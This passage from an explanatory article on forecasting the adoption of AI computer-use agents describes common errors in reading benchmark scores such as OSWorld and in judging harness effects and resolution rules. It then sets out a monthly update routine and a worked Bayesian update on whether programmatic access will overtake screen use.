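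METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which limits how far a forecaster can extend the software trend. The trend also measures only skill, so it can't show whether agents will choose to operate screens or use code and APIs.

### Five common errors

A change in an old model's score is often the first sign that a benchmark has changed. A trader in Manifold's OSWorld market compared results before and after the July 2025 revision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while OpenAI's screen agent fell from 36% to about 31% with 100 steps. Because the changes went in opposite directions, no single correction could make the old and new scores comparable. OSWorld 2.0 scores also need careful comparison. Yutori ranks Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, although the two models attempted different sets of tasks.

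Gains from an improved harness can be mistaken for gains from a new model. In July 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, both with 100 steps. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% when it could choose among ten. OpenAI claims that computer use became 1.9 times faster on a web-browsing test, but that figure combines the effects of GPT-6 Astra and an updated Codex harness. To separate the two effects, a forecaster needs to run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one.

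People also mistake a launch for adoption. One sign of this is a usage estimate whose only new evidence is a press release. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents in 2025 but that the agents would struggle to gain widespread use. The AI Futures Project graded this as correct, citing ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. Someone who raised a usage forecast because of that launch would have moved it in the wrong direction.

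Changes in definitions are harder to guard against, because they can happen after everyone has made a forecast. Lifland, one of the survey's creators, told Manifold's traders that the OSWorld question should use the original benchmark, even if he had to estimate the score, but the question resolved on a score from the revised version. Another question in the survey asked whether OpenAI would report a "high" risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI changed its risk categories in April 2025, so Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's final table lists it as YES. The median forecast of 30% would score 0.49 if the question resolved YES and would not be scored if it resolved as ambiguous.

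Finally, one release date can decide how a question resolves. Before 11 December 2025, the best verified OSWorld score was 69.9%. If Simular had submitted its result three weeks later, the Manifold market would probably have resolved to 60–70% instead of 70–80%. Agents' abilities would have been almost the same either way. A forecaster can reduce this problem by asking about several dates, or about the average over a quarter.

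### A routine for updating

The forecaster should keep every old forecast, with its date and reasons, and add a new one when the evidence changes. Some evidence is worth checking monthly, but the more expensive tests can wait until there is a major release.

| When | What to check | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Which of the office's programs gained or lost a complete API or connector, and whether agents have permission to use it | Access |
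| Monthly | A labelled sample of recent jobs, including failures | Take-up |
| Monthly | API fees and limits, and any change to the benchmarks or definitions that will settle a question | Access, or the question's wording |
| Only at a major model or harness release | The fixed set of tasks on both routes, with the old and new versions of the model and harness | Success rates and cost per success |
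| Only at a major release | Which route the new agent takes on the same jobs when both are open | Take-up |

Small monthly changes will mostly be noise. If the share is about 42%, a sample of 50 jobs has a margin of error of about 14 points. A five-point rise in one month is therefore no reason to change the forecast, though a similar rise across several months might be.

The forecaster updates the forecast whenever a usage report appears. Suppose an AI company reports in July 2027 that the programmatic share of its customers' work outside software development rose by seven points in six months. The forecaster estimates how likely a rise of at least five points would be under each of the three outcomes for 2029. A takeover requires the share to rise by 28 points in three years, or almost five every six months, so a rise of at least five points would be fairly likely under that outcome. It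 would be less likely under a lasting mixture and rare under a stall.

Forecasters using Bayes' rule multiply each earlier probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome is going to happen, then divide each result by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Before the report | Chance of such a report | Product | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
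| Takeover | 25% | 50% | 0.125 | 44% |
| Stall | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 | 3% |
| Lasting mixture | 60% | 25% | 0.15 | 53% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.2825** | **100%** |

The chances in the middle column are judgements and should reflect the report's weaknesses. The share could also have risen because the company gained customers whose software already had good APIs. If that seems quite possible, the three chances should be closer together, perhaps 40% for a takeover, 20% for a stall and 30% for a mixture. The probability of a takeover then rises only to 32%, and the probability of a stall is still 10%. News articles about the same report add no evidence, so the forecaster should apply the update only once.
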